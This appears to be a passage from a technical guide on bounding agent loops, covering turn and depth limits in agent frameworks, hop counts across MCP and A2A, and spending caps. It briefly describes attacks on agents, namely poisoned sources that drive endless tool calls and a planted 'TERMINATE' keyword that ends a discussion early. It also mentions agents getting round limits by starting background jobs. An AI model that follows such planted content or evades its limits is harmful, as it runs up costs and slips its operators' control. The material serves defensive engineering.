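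The figures work out to more than four calls a second, so many calls probably ran at the same time. They also work out to about $3.30 per call, the price of more than 800,000 input tokens at $4 per million. Either the prompts were enormous or the agent was also paying for other services. A test should therefore count simultaneous calls and non-token charges as well as turns.

A real model may stop before it reaches the limit being tested. It might give up after two errors, as Ash stopped checking its files once they no longer changed. The tester should first replace the model with a script that always asks for another call, which uses no tokens and behaves the same way every time. A second round with the real model can then show how it handles the error messages and whether it looks for a way round the limit, such as starting a background job.

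The tester also needs a separate emergency stop, because a test that finds an unbounded loop won't end by itself. If the worst-case calculation allows 40 turns, the stop could be at 80, and any run that reaches turn 41 has failed. The count should come from the model provider and the tools' logs, since an agent's report may leave out retries. After the run ends, the tester should check for leftover processes and scheduled jobs. The tests should use the planned deployment settings, because a limit that works on a developer's computer may be missing from the deployed version.

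The test has to check calls and spending as well as the answer, because the answer can stay correct under an attack like the one by Zhou and colleagues. The test set should also include the largest legitimate tasks the system has to handle, to catch limits so tight that normal work fails.

### Forcepoint's comparison with and without limits

In September 2026, Forcepoint published a simulation of the endless-items fault, based on a scenario in OWASP's 2026 list. According to SC Media, a research agent received a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics. Without a call budget or recursion limit, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A version with a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker made one call, which cost $0.02.

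The 500-fold difference depends on how Forcepoint set up the demonstration. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh told SC Media that the company had capped the calls at 500 and priced each at two cents. With a cap of 5,000, the unprotected agent could have spent $100. Singh notes that a real source could return several items per call, so costs could grow much faster. At five items per call, the agent would pass 500 calls in the fourth round of follow-ups. The demonstration used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and Forcepoint says it has not seen this attack in practice.

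Forcepoint, which TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* describes as a data security company, sells products in this field and has an interest in showing a large difference. Still, the simulation shows that an agent can follow its instructions and keep spending until something outside it intervenes. The protected agent had all three controls, so the simulation doesn't show which of them made the difference. An operator could repeat the test with one control switched on at a time.

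A control that stops the protected agent after one call may also stop legitimate work, because a research agent often has good reason to follow several related topics. The same test should therefore include a genuine source with a long list of relevant links, and the agent should be able to finish that task within its limits.

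## Setting turn, depth and fan-out limits in agent frameworks

Most agent frameworks have a setting that limits how long a run can last, but these settings count different things, and a limit on one agent may not cover the agents it calls. To judge whether a system is limited, an operator mainly needs to know whether a nested agent (one that another agent calls as a subtask) counts against its caller's limit or starts with a new one.

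### What a turn limit counts

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, runs the usual loop of model calls and tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a handoff switches to the other agent inside the same loop. The run ends when the model replies with text and no tool calls. The `max_turns` setting caps the number of passes through the loop. The default is 10, according to Tessl, a third-party site that documents software packages.

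All agents in a chain of handoffs share one turn count. When the phone company's billing and technical support agents pass a customer back and forth, each handoff uses a turn, so the default limit would end the run after ten turns.

The limit doesn't help when each message starts a new run. Suppose the buyer's and supplier's agents both use this SDK, and each program starts a run whenever a message arrives. Replying "thank you" takes one turn, and the next message resets the count. The two agents could thank each other for a week without either using more than one of its ten turns per run.

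LangGraph treats an agent system as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code, such as a model call or a tool call. Its recursion_limit caps the number of steps the graph takes. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, uses a cycle of two nodes in *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* to show how a graph can reach this limit. In a simple agent, each turn takes one step for the model and one for its tools, so a limit of 25 steps allows about 12 turns.

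In July 2026, LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gave 25 as LangGraph's default recursion limit and as the lowest value that one LangChain component accepts. If a developer enters a lower number, such as 10, that component ignores it and uses the next setting or the default. A reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes source code that reads the default from an environment variable, so the limit on a server may differ from the one on a developer's laptop.

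Steps are a poor measure of spending because nodes that run in parallel share one step. A node that starts 50 model calls at once uses one of the 25 steps, and so does a node that calls the model in a loop, however many times the loop runs.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK gives developers the loop behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* listed no default limit on turns in September 2026, so by default a run continues until the model stops requesting tools or something outside the run stops it.

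It is also easy to be off by one when setting the SDK's turn limit. In September, Anthropic described the limit as counting only turns with tool calls, but in November it told developers to allow one more turn for the final answer. If an agent needs three turns with tools and then a written reply, a limit of three is enough under the September description. Under the November one, the agent would finish the work but stop before it could report the result.

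### What happens to unfinished work

The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an exception when a run reaches its turn limit, which stops the program unless its code handles the exception. In a forum post, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports losing both the final answer and the last tool result this way. The developer caught the exception and tried one more round of tool calls, which raised the same exception again.

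A developer can avoid this by supplying an error handler, a function that returns a prepared reply when the run reaches its limit. In the JavaScript version, the handler receives the run's history and its output so far, so it can also pass on partial results.

LangGraph also raises an exception. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* suggests running the graph with a higher limit if it needs more steps. Work done before the error is lost unless the program saves the graph's state as it runs, which LangGraph calls checkpointing.

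When an agent reaches its turn limit, the Claude Agent SDK returns an error_max_turns result. It contains no answer, but it includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID, which a program can use to resume the session later with the earlier work still in its history. For a single request, the SDK also raises an error after returning the result, so a program that doesn't expect one may crash before it saves the ID.

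### Whether a nested agent shares the count

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer can turn an agent into a tool that other agents call. In the source code of OpenAI's *Agents* as of early 2026, each such call starts a separate run that doesn't inherit the parent's turn limit. The nested run gets the default of ten turns unless the developer sets another limit on that tool. A parent limited to three turns can therefore still lead to 33 model calls, three of its own and ten from a nested run started in each turn.

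By default, a nested run that reaches its limit doesn't stop its parent either. The SDK converts the exception into an error message and returns it to the parent's model as the tool's result. The model may then call the same agent again, which allows another ten turns. If the developer turns this conversion off, the exception goes up to the parent's run.

LangGraph can nest one graph inside another as a subgraph. In the forum thread *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a developer describes a subgraph that hits its step limit and raises an error in the parent agent, and wants the parent to retry with adjusted settings or fall back to something safer. A retry could multiply the steps, as it does in OpenAI's SDK. The thread doesn't settle whether a subgraph's steps also count against its parent's limit, so a developer should assume they don't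 until a test shows otherwise.

Anthropic states that Claude's subagents share their parent's spending budget, but it gives no equivalent rule for turns, so the same cautious assumption applies.

In any framework, a simple test shows whether a parent agent and its child share a turn count. The tester replaces both models with scripts, so that the parent calls the child on every turn and the child always calls a harmless tool. The tester then limits the parent to five turns and leaves the child's limit at its default. The agents share a count if the run ends after five model calls in total, but not if the child alone makes more than five.

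| Framework | What it counts | Default | At the limit | Partial work | Nested agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, early 2026 | Passes through the loop, including handoffs | 10 | Exception, or a reply from the developer's handler | Lost unless the program recovers it | Starts a new count |
| LangGraph, July 2026 | Steps of the graph | 25 | Exception | Kept if the program saves state | Test it; assume a new count |
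| Claude Agent SDK, autumn 2026 | Turns, with one needed for the final answer | No limit | Error result with no answer | Kept in a session that can resume | Test it; assume a new count |

The same test works for AutoGen, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which use other names for their limits. CrewAI calls its iteration cap max_iter. AutoGen has a max_turns setting for conversations and lets a developer write a function that decides whether a message ends the chat. Teams that move from AutoGen to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, should repeat the test, because a stopping condition that worked in the old code may be missing from the new.

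Developers don't always use the available settings. Of the 68 unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 22 were in AutoGen projects, four in CrewAI projects and three in ADK projects. Their scan counts a framework's default as a valid bound, so no default covered the AutoGen loops. The counts don't show which framework is safest, because the paper doesn't give the number of projects scanned for each one.

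LangGraph had 23 of the failures, despite its default limit of 25 steps. Loops inside a single node may explain some of them. The NVIDIA assistant described earlier loops inside one function, so a cap on steps between functions would not stop it.

### How group conversations end

A group chat, in which several agents post to one conversation, needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is a message cap, which ends the chat after a set number of messages, whatever the agents write. The cap may interrupt useful work, so it helps to reserve the last message for an agent that summarises what the group has settled and what is still open.

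A message cap can still allow many model calls, because an agent may take ten turns of tool use to write one message. At that rate, a cap of 20 messages allows 200 model calls. If a coordinator can reopen a finished chat, the count restarts each time it does.

Another common rule ends the chat when a message contains a keyword, such as "TERMINATE". This can end a chat too early, for example when an agent writes "I'll say TERMINATE once the figures are checked". A quoted web page could also contain the word, and an attacker could plant it there to end a discussion before a reviewer objects. The rule can also fail to stop the chat, for example when an agent writes "we're finished here" instead. The developer can prevent most false endings by accepting the keyword only from one named agent, and only when it is the entire message.

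Some developers have a separate model read the conversation and judge whether the task is complete. The judge can recognize a phrase like "we're finished here", but each check adds a model call. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads about 10 million tokens over 200 messages of 500 tokens each. At $4 per million tokens, that costs about $40, nearly as much as the $46 the two agents cost in the earlier example. Reading only the last few messages costs far less, but the judge may then miss a requirement from the start of the conversation. A judge can also keep finding the task incomplete, like the reviewer that never approves.

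Agents can also declare themselves finished. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can name a tool, such as one that submits a report, and the run ends as soon as the agent uses it. The tool's output becomes the final answer without another model call. But an agent may submit the report too soon or never submit it. Simply saying that it is finished is weaker still, because this has no effect unless the program acts on it, as in Ash's case on Discord.

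A developer can require the model to call a tool, but a run in OpenAI's SDK normally ends only when the model replies without calling one. If the requirement applied to every turn, the agent could never finish, so the SDK drops it by default after the first tool call. A developer who turns this feature off has to give the run another way to end.

Keywords, judges and declarations can save money by ending a chat early, but they don't guarantee a limit on its length because each depends on what a model writes. Hou and colleagues list model-controlled termination as a cause in 26 of the 68 failures, across 19 projects. A program should therefore check for these stopping signals alongside a message cap and stop at whichever comes first.

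### Caps on subagents and on replies

A turn limit on each agent doesn't restrict the number of agents. Two systems have settings that do, and one of them changed its default sharply in 2026.

| System | Levels of subagents | Active at once | Total over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, May 2026 | 1 | 5 per agent, 8 overall | No cap |
| OpenClaw, September 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent, 8 overall | No cap |
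| OpenAI multi-agent beta, November 2026 | No limit | 3 in the whole tree | No cap |

In May, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* described a default that prevented subagents from starting their own subagents. By September, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* described a default of five levels, the highest value the setting accepts. If every agent starts five subagents, the older default allows six agents, including the main one, and the newer default allows 3,906. An upgrade could have raised the limit for an operator who never changed the setting, so it is safer to write the depth limit into the configuration even if it matches the default.

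OpenClaw enforces its depth limit by withholding the tool that starts subagents from any agent at the deepest permitted level, so nothing the model writes can take the chain any deeper. Changes to the limit also apply to existing sessions, so an operator can lower it while a tree of agents is growing.

The other caps limit how many subagents can be active at the same time, so a new one can start when another finishes. This slows spending but doesn't stop it. If eight subagents each take a turn every ten seconds, they make 2,880 model calls an hour. At $0.039 a call, the average in the earlier ten-turn example, the bill is about $112 an hour for as long as agents keep starting others.

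OpenAI has a beta feature that lets a model start and coordinate subagents through the Responses API, which programs use to call its models. The feature caps how many subagents can run at once, counting those at all depths together, which is stricter than a cap on each parent. But it has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents. OpenAI suggests instructing the model when to delegate, but instructions to a model aren't an effective bound.

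A time limit is useful where nothing caps the total. In May, OpenClaw set no time limit on subagents by default. A looping subagent that takes a turn every ten seconds would stop after about 90 turns with a 15-minute limit. Stopping an agent in OpenClaw also stops the subagents below it, so an operator doesn't have to find and stop each one.

Agents that exchange messages need a cap on replies. In version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw's *Session tools* limited the exchange after one agent messaged another to five turns by default, and the operator could set the limit anywhere from 0 to 20. The receiving agent could end the exchange sooner with a fixed code, so it had the option of silence that Ash lacked on Discord.

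This cap covers only messages that agents send through OpenClaw's own messaging tool, so it would probably not have stopped a relay like the one between Ash and Flux, which ran in a Discord channel. The limit also seems to apply to each initial message separately. If so, an agent that sends a new message instead of replying gets another five turns.

A Claude Code session refuses further messages after a rapid burst, as Anthropic described in August 2026. This cap stops two agents that answer each other within seconds, but two agents that reply every ten minutes would never trigger it.

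### A run that exceeds its plan while every agent obeys

Suppose a travel company builds a trip planner with the OpenAI Agents SDK. A coordinator calls a flight agent and a hotel agent as tools, and each of the three has the default limit of ten turns. The developer expects the coordinator to call each specialist once and plans for at most 30 model calls. With the prompt sizes of the earlier delegation example, ten turns cost about $0.39, so the developer budgets $1.17.

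The flight-search service changes its date format, and every search fails. The flight agent tries different dates until it runs out of turns. The SDK returns an error message to the coordinator, which reasonably tries again. The coordinator calls the flight agent on nine turns and writes an apology on the tenth. The run makes 100 model calls and costs about $3.90. No agent exceeds ten turns, and no exception reaches the program because the SDK converts each one into a message.

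Then the developer adds a fare agent, which the flight agent calls to check ticket rules, and the fare service fails as well. Each flight agent now spends nine turns calling fare agents that fail and one turn giving up, and the coordinator still starts nine flight agents. The total is 910 calls, as in the earlier delegation tree, and they cost about $35.

| Situation | Model calls | Approximate cost |
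|---|---|---|
| The developer's plan | 30 | $1.17 |
| Flight searches fail | 100 | $3.90 |
| Fare checks fail too | 910 | $35 |
| Flight searches fail, with a shared counter | 36 | $1.40 |

The fix starts with one counter for the whole run. In this SDK, the developer can pass a run an object that holds data for its tools. Every nested run receives the same object, so all agents share a counter stored there. The developer can also supply a function that runs immediately before each model call, adds one to the counter, and raises an error if the allowance is used up. Nested runs inherit this function unless the developer gives them different settings.

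The function must add to the counter before the model call, because otherwise several agents running in parallel could read the same old total and all proceed. The SDK's other callbacks, known as run hooks, don't pass to nested runs automatically, so a counter in the coordinator's hooks would miss most of the calls.

The developer also needs to reserve some calls for the coordinator. If the whole run may make 40 calls, the function can refuse further calls from the specialists once the count reaches 35. In the flight failure, the coordinator makes one call and the flight agent makes ten, and this happens three times, for a total of 33. The coordinator makes call 34, a fourth flight agent makes call 35, and the function refuses that agent's next call. The coordinator receives the error and writes its answer on call 36.

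The coordinator might call the flight agent again at that point. The SDK can hide a tool from the model based on the run's data, so the developer can hide both specialists once the count reaches 35. With no tools to call, the coordinator can only answer.

The shared counter would also hold the 910-call run to 40, but it doesn't ensure that those calls are useful. Suppose a change to the tool lists lets the flight and fare agents call each other, and each asks the other for help on its first turn. They would build a chain of 34 waiting agents, none of which had answered anything, before the counter blocked the next call. A depth limit would stop the chain after two levels. The simplest way to set one here is to give the fare agent no agents to call, so it has to reply with what it knows. The developer should keep both controls, because the depth limit alone would still allow the 910 calls.

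The counter exists only in one program's memory. If the flight agent moved to another company's server, that server would count nothing against it.

### Choosing the number

A good limit is high enough for nearly all legitimate runs and low enough that the operator can afford a run that reaches it. The operator can find the minimum from logs of successful runs, counting in the framework's own unit. In LangGraph that unit is the step, and each turn takes about two steps.

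Suppose the shop has logs of 1,000 successful runs by one agent. Half finished within 4 turns, 900 within 8, 990 within 15 and 999 within 22, and the longest took 31. The table shows the cost of each possible limit, using the trip planner's prompt sizes.

| Turn limit | Successful runs it would have cut off | Highest cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | $0.30 |
| 15 | 10 | $0.66 |
| 22 | 1 | $1.12 |
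| 31 | 0 | $1.86 |

With a limit of 8, based on the average run, the agent would fail 100 customers in every 1,000 and spend about $30 on work that produces no answer. Many of those customers would ask again and fail again. A limit of 22 would cut off one run in the sample, but each real loop would cost 82 cents more before it stopped. A limit of 8 would waste less money only if more than about 35 runs in every 1,000 were loops. The lower limit looks better if an attacker can start loops at will, although a cap on daily spending deals with that threat more directly.

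If an agent already has a limit of 15 turns, its logs will show no successful run longer than that, and the operator can't tell how many tasks needed 20. The operator should repeat a sample of the runs that hit the limit in a test system with twice the allowance. If most of them finish, the limit is too low. If most keep going without new results, raising the limit would only increase costs.

The longest runs are also worth checking by hand before the operator bases a limit on them. In a run of 31 turns, the agent may have handled an order with many parcels, or it may have retried a broken tool 20 times and then succeeded by luck. In the second case, fixing the tool would let the operator use a lower limit. If the long runs all come from one kind of task, that task can have its own limit.

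With nested agents, the log should record the total number of model calls in each run, including every subagent's. Setting a separate limit for each agent brings back the multiplication described earlier. If a parent and its subagents each get 22 turns, and the parent calls one subagent per turn, the run can make 506 calls. In the Claude Agent SDK, the "usage" field covers only the main agent's loop, and a separate field covers the whole tree. An operator who logs "usage" instead of the whole-tree field will set the limit too low for runs that delegate.

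Developers can then set the shared counter's ceiling the same way as the single agent's limit. If 999 of 1,000 successful trip-planner runs used at most 28 calls in total, a ceiling of 40 leaves room for harder trips and for the coordinator's last answer. Each agent can keep its own generous limit within that ceiling.

An operator who can resume stopped runs can more easily set a low initial limit. With the Claude Agent SDK, a program could pause a long run at 15 turns, show a person what the agent has done, and continue from the same point if the work looks sound. This suits a supervised coding task much better than a customer chat, where the person waiting would experience the pause as a failure.

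The limit needs rechecking whenever the model, instructions or tools change. A new model may take more small steps for the same task, so a limit based on last month's logs could cut off good runs. Operators can spot this quickly by tracking the share of runs that reach the limit. If it jumps after an update, they can read a few of those runs to see whether the agents are looping or just taking more steps.

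## Carrying limits across services and organisations

The trip planner's shared counter misses any work that starts when the flight agent posts its question to a message queue, which stores messages until another program collects them. That program starts a new run with its counter at zero because the message doesn't include the number of earlier calls. If the answer goes back through the queue and starts another flight agent, that agent's counter also starts at zero.

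Email, code-review comments and requests to another company's agent break the count in the same way. A comment records its author and text but not the run that produced it. Each program receives a series of short, separate requests, all well within its limits. To recognise the loop, the programs need a number that is passed along with the work.

### Packets, phone calls and email

Internet packets carry such a number in a field called time to live. The sending computer sets it, and each router subtracts at least one before forwarding the packet. If the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet. The field has eight bits, so it can't start above 255, and many computers start at 64. Routers don't need a record of the packet or its route, but the method works only if every router subtracts.

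Internet telephony uses a similar field, Max-Forwards, and is a closer comparison to agents because some devices in a phone network receive a call request on one side and write a new request on the other, much as an agent does when it asks another agent for help. Kaplan and Pascual (2014), in *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)*, call the field the last defence against unbounded loops and note that loops would end if these devices at least copied its value into the new request and reduced it.

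In email, the count goes up: each server that handles a message adds a line beginning "Received" to its header, and servers refuse messages with too many of these lines. The limit has to exceed the longest legitimate route. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, notes that some genuine messages have 20 or more such lines. In the Exim-users mailing list thread *suspected mail loop* (2023), an administrator traced a suspected loop to a message from IBM that really had passed through 29 servers. A limit of 25, typical for the mail server sendmail, would have rejected it.

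Counting these lines catches only a single message that keeps moving. Bernstein explains on his site, cr.yp.to, that a reply is a new message with a new header, and so is a bounce, the notice that a message could not be delivered. Two agents that keep thanking each other by email therefore form a loop that the count misses. Axway's *Detecting routing and message loops using EMF*, a support article, describes email software that automatically detects a circulating message at 100 Received lines. For a loop of new messages, an administrator has to find something the messages have in common and write a rule to stop them.

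Email's other protection is a label that programs add to their automatic replies. Under RFC 3834, the internet standard for automatic responses, other responders should not answer a message with this label. This rule would end the exchange of thanks after one reply, but it would also prevent two agents from arranging a delivery by email. Agents that need to talk to each other therefore need a count as well as a label.

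### How AWS Lambda follows an event

Amazon's AWS Lambda service runs a customer's code when an event arrives, such as a message in a queue. Code that puts a message back into the same queue triggers itself. In July 2023, AWS (2023) began stopping such loops after 16 recursive calls.

AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how Lambda stops a function from triggering itself endlessly. When the function sends a message to another supported service, Amazon's programming library attaches a count of how many times the original event has started the function. In a sample header on AWS's Compute Blog, a short code for the function is followed by the number 5, for five starts. After about 16 starts, Lambda blocks the next one. The customer's code doesn't have to handle the count, so nothing a model writes can change it. The feature is on by default and has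 covered all of Amazon's commercial regions since 31 August 2026, according to AWS (2026).

The count continues only if every service on the path passes it on. Lambda detects loops through its own functions, two messaging services and Amazon's file storage. It does not detect loops that pass through the database DynamoDB or loops in which the function uses an outdated library. It would presumably also miss a loop in which an agent on Lambda posts comments to an outside code-hosting site, because the site's notification would arrive as a new event.

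| System | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internet packets | Routers | 255 at most, often 64 at the start |
| sendmail, typical setting | Received lines | 25 |
| Postfix, default according to a list member | Received lines | 50 |
| qmail | Received or Delivered-To lines | 100 |
| Cisco's email gateway | Received lines | 100 |
| AWS Lambda | Starts of a function by one event | About 16 |

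All these limits cap the length of a chain, but a chain can branch. If every run of a Lambda function sent two messages, and each message carried its own count, 16 levels would allow 65,535 runs. If each run included an agent costing $0.39, the price of ten turns in the earlier examples, the total would be about $25,600. Bernstein calls hop counting a weapon of last resort and warns that even a finite loop can do damage.

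### What MCP limits

In the Model Context Protocol, a client (the program that runs the agent) calls tools on a server. The server may belong to another company and may itself run agents. The July 2026 revision of the specification distinguishes what implementations "must" do from what they "should" do.

| Provision | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server limits the rate of tool calls | Required | Each server chooses its own rate |
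| Client sets a timeout for each request | Recommended | The clock starts again with every request |
| Maximum timeout, even if the server reports progress | Recommended | Covers one request |
| Both sides limit tool loops when a server borrows the client's model | Recommended | Covers only this feature, now deprecated |
| Cap on repeated requests for more input | Left to the software | Defaults differ |

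The rate limit in the table comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and the timeouts from Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026). None of the provisions in the table covers a chain of requests through several servers. The revision's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes no hop count, shared deadline or cost limit.

The new version removes sessions, which tied a client's calls together and could have helped a server count them. It treats every request separately, so a server that needs to connect calls has to issue an identifier, which the model then includes in its next call. This works for a shopping cart but is a weak basis for a limit, because a model restarts the count if it leaves out the identifier or requests a new one.

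The revision also documents standard fields for tracing a request across services. These are mainly used in logs, but programs copy them without involving the model. One field, baggage, can hold values that companies choose, so cooperating companies could use it to carry a hop count and a deadline. Requests now also carry tool names in their HTTP headers, so a gateway (a program between clients and servers) can count calls to each tool without reading their contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

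A server can also answer a tool call by asking for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets a server do this repeatedly and sets no maximum. The official Python library stops after ten rounds by default and raises an error, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. The Ruby library's support for older clients stops after eight, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. Developers who want a time limit for the whole exchange have to write it themselves.

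These caps would not stop the malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because each of its steps would count as a new, completed call.

### What A2A carries

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is meant for requests between agents built by different companies. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two standard parameters that can accompany any request. One gives the protocol version and the other lists optional extensions, so neither holds a hop count or a deadline. A request can also carry free-form metadata, and an extension can define the meaning of particular fields. Two companies can therefore agree to send a hop count and a deadline as metadata, but an agent outside the agreement has no reason to pass them on.

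A deadline is important because, under the protocol, a request waits until the other agent finishes, fails or needs input, unless the caller asks for an immediate return. A caller that gives up can ask to cancel the task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed, so the other agent may keep working on an answer that nobody will read.

A2A also treats each agent as a closed box. According to an article published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol doesn't describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. A company that sends a request can't see whether the work has moved to a third company or is on its way back to the sender.

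### A loop between three companies

Suppose a customer emails a shop, company A, to ask why a parcel is late. A's agent asks the agent of the carrier, company B. The parcel is stuck at customs, so B's agent asks the agent of a customs broker, company C. C's agent needs a description of the goods, so it asks A's agent. A's order record has no description, so A's agent asks B's agent, since the carrier has the shipping form. B's agent treats this as a new question about a parcel stuck at customs and asks C's agent again.

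Each agent spends ten turns (about 100 seconds and $0.39) before it asks the next one. The shop's program gives the task a hop limit of 8 and a deadline ten minutes after the customer's email. When a program passes the work on, it subtracts one from the hop limit and gives the next agent a deadline one minute earlier than its own, to leave time for the reply. An agent with no hops or no time left has to answer with what it knows.

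| Time after the email | Request | Hop count | Reply due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:40 | A asks B | 8 | 9:00 |
| 3:20 | B asks C | 7 | 8:00 |
| 5:00 | C asks A | 6 | 7:00 |
| 6:40 | A would ask B again | 5 | 6:00, already past |

At 6:40, A's program refuses the fourth request, and A's agent tells C that it has no description. C still has time to reply to B, and B to A, so the customer gets an incomplete answer within ten minutes. The four runs cost $1.56 in total.

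With a one-hour deadline, the hop count would stop the loop first. The eighth request would reach C with a count of 1, and C could not pass it on, so there would be nine runs, costing $3.51. If each agent sent two requests instead of one, the hop limit alone would allow 511 runs, costing about $199. Adding the ten-minute deadline would reduce that to 15 runs, so the two limits work best together.

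A message can carry its deadline as a clock time or as the number of seconds remaining. A clock time depends on the companies' clocks agreeing. Sending the seconds remaining avoids that problem, but an hour spent waiting in a queue would not be subtracted from them.

### When one company drops the count

Now suppose the carrier replaces its agent software. The new version reads the shop's request and writes its own request to the broker, without the hop count or the deadline. The broker's program treats the request as new and assigns it 8 hops and ten minutes. The broker sends the shop a request with a count of 7, the shop sends the carrier one with a count of 6, and the carrier drops the count again. The count never gets below 6, and the broker sets a new deadline on every pass.

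One pass takes five minutes, so each company handles 288 requests a day and pays about $112 for them. Together they spend $337 a day on one parcel. Cisco describes the same fault in email, where removing the Received line is a common cause of runaway loops.

The broker could treat a missing count as 2. Its agent could then ask the shop one question, and the shop's agent would have to answer without asking anyone else. This would end the loop on the first pass, but it would also restrict honest customers whose software doesn't send a count, and it would fail if the carrier wrote a fresh 8 into each request. A program can refuse any count above its own maximum, but it can't check whether a count within that maximum is accurate.

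### What each company has to count for itself

The shop therefore needs counts it can keep without relying on anyone else. The usual first step is to cap requests from each peer (each outside company's agent), but the cap has to be high enough for normal business. If the broker usually sends 1,000 requests a day and the cap is 2,000, a loop that adds 288 stays under the cap and goes unnoticed.

Counting requests separately for each peer and order works much better. If the shop's program accepts three requests a day from the broker about any one order, it refuses the fourth, 20 minutes after the customer's email. By then the three companies have made 12 runs, costing $4.68 in total. The order number has to come from the shop's own records, because a task identifier supplied by the broker may be different on every pass. Axway asks email administrators to write this kind of rule by hand, based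 on something that all the looping messages share.

The shop should also track its total spending on each order, regardless of which agent sends the request. Requests about one order may arrive through several peers, each within its own cap, and one request may start many subagents. With a limit of $2 per order, the shop could pay for five of these runs, and its program would reject a sixth before calling a model. The run budget covers how to divide that money among subagents.

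The broker also needs to count the requests it sends. The MCP specification recommends that clients show tool errors to the model so that it can correct its input and try again. The broker's model may treat the shop's refusal as such an error and keep asking. The shop can refuse with little compute, but each attempt uses another of the broker's turns, and only the broker can prevent that.

### Who pays

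By default, each company pays for the model calls its own agents make. AWS warns that it charges customers for unintended loops, and OpenAI did not refund Albergotti for his. When a loop involves several companies, each is billed for its share, even if only one of them caused it.

MCP's sampling feature lets a server ask the client to run a model on its behalf, so the client's operator pays for the model use and the server needs no account with a model provider. For safety and security, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) recommends that clients limit the rate of these requests and let users refuse them, and both measures would also limit the cost. The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling and advises servers to call model providers directly, which moves the cost to the server's operator. Existing software may use sampling for at least another year.

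Charges between the companies can make a loop worse. Suppose the carrier and the broker each charge $0.50 per request, and the shop charges nothing. Each company also spends $0.39 per pass on its own agent. On each pass, the shop pays the carrier $0.50 and loses $0.89 in total. The carrier pays the broker the $0.50 it received and loses $0.39. The broker keeps its $0.50 and gains $0.11. Over a day, the shop loses about $256 and the broker gains about $32, so the broker has no financial reason to look for the fault.

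The companies would have to settle by contract who owes what after a loop, because neither MCP's rate limits and timeouts nor A2A's two standard parameters determine it. A useful clause would require each party to pass on the hop count and the deadline, would cap billable requests per order, and would make requests sent after the deadline free of charge. The shop would also need its own log of requests by order, because the carrier that dropped the count has no record that its requests belonged to one loop.

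## Setting token and money budgets

The shop in the last example could refuse a sixth run on an order because its program added up the cost of the earlier runs. Few spending controls do this. Some only send a notification, and others cut off access when an account's total spending for the month gets too high. An operator who has one kind may wrongly assume it does what another kind does.

| Control | What it counts | When it acts | What a loop can still cost |
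|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Spending on an account or project | After the spending, by notification | Everything until a person steps in |
| Monthly cap | All runs on one key, project or account | Up to several minutes after the total reaches the cap | The rest of the month's allowance, plus any overrun |
| Cap per person | One employee's spending per day, week or month | At that person's next request | The rest of that person's allowance |
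| Run budget | One run, including every agent in it | Before each model call | That run's budget, and the same again in the next run |

An alert works against slow losses, such as a loop that costs $100 a day, because someone has time to read the email and shut the loop down. With the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour, they would have had only minutes to do so.

A monthly cap limits the total loss, but how much a loop can spend before reaching it depends on when in the month the loop starts. Suppose a company normally spends $6,000 a month and sets a cap of $10,000. A loop that starts on the first of the month can use nearly all of the $10,000, and then every agent on the account, including the customer chat, stops until the next month. A loop the size of the earlier 1,000-message conversation, which cost about $1,029, would not reach the cap even when added to the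 normal spending.

### What the providers enforce, and how fast

OpenAI's *Spend limits* covers alerts and hard limits. A hard limit applies to a whole organisation or to one project. Once spending reaches it, requests fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit. The operator has to switch enforcement on as well as enter a figure. OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous", so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

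Anyone with an older OpenAI budget should check that switch. A reply in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes older documentation, under which requests continued after a project exceeded its budget. Torii, a software vendor, says OpenAI removed hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed automatic monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 in late 2026, depending on the account's tier. An operator can set a lower limit for the organisation or for a workspace, which is a division of the account. But a limit on the default workspace may not count spending by Claude Managed Agents sessions or stop them, so an operator who runs those agents there needs a limit on the whole organisation as well.

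Google has the longest stated delay. Google's *Billing* says that spending data for the Gemini API can lag by up to about ten minutes, and *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) says that users are responsible for what they spend in that time. In its first ten minutes, a loop like the earlier two-agent conversation would cost about $5 at ten seconds a message. The accounting agent would have spent more than $8,000 in the same time.

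Google also warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may overrun a project's cap. A ten-minute delay could not explain the unconfirmed report of a research job that ran for 92 hours despite an €8 cap, but this warning makes the report easier to believe.

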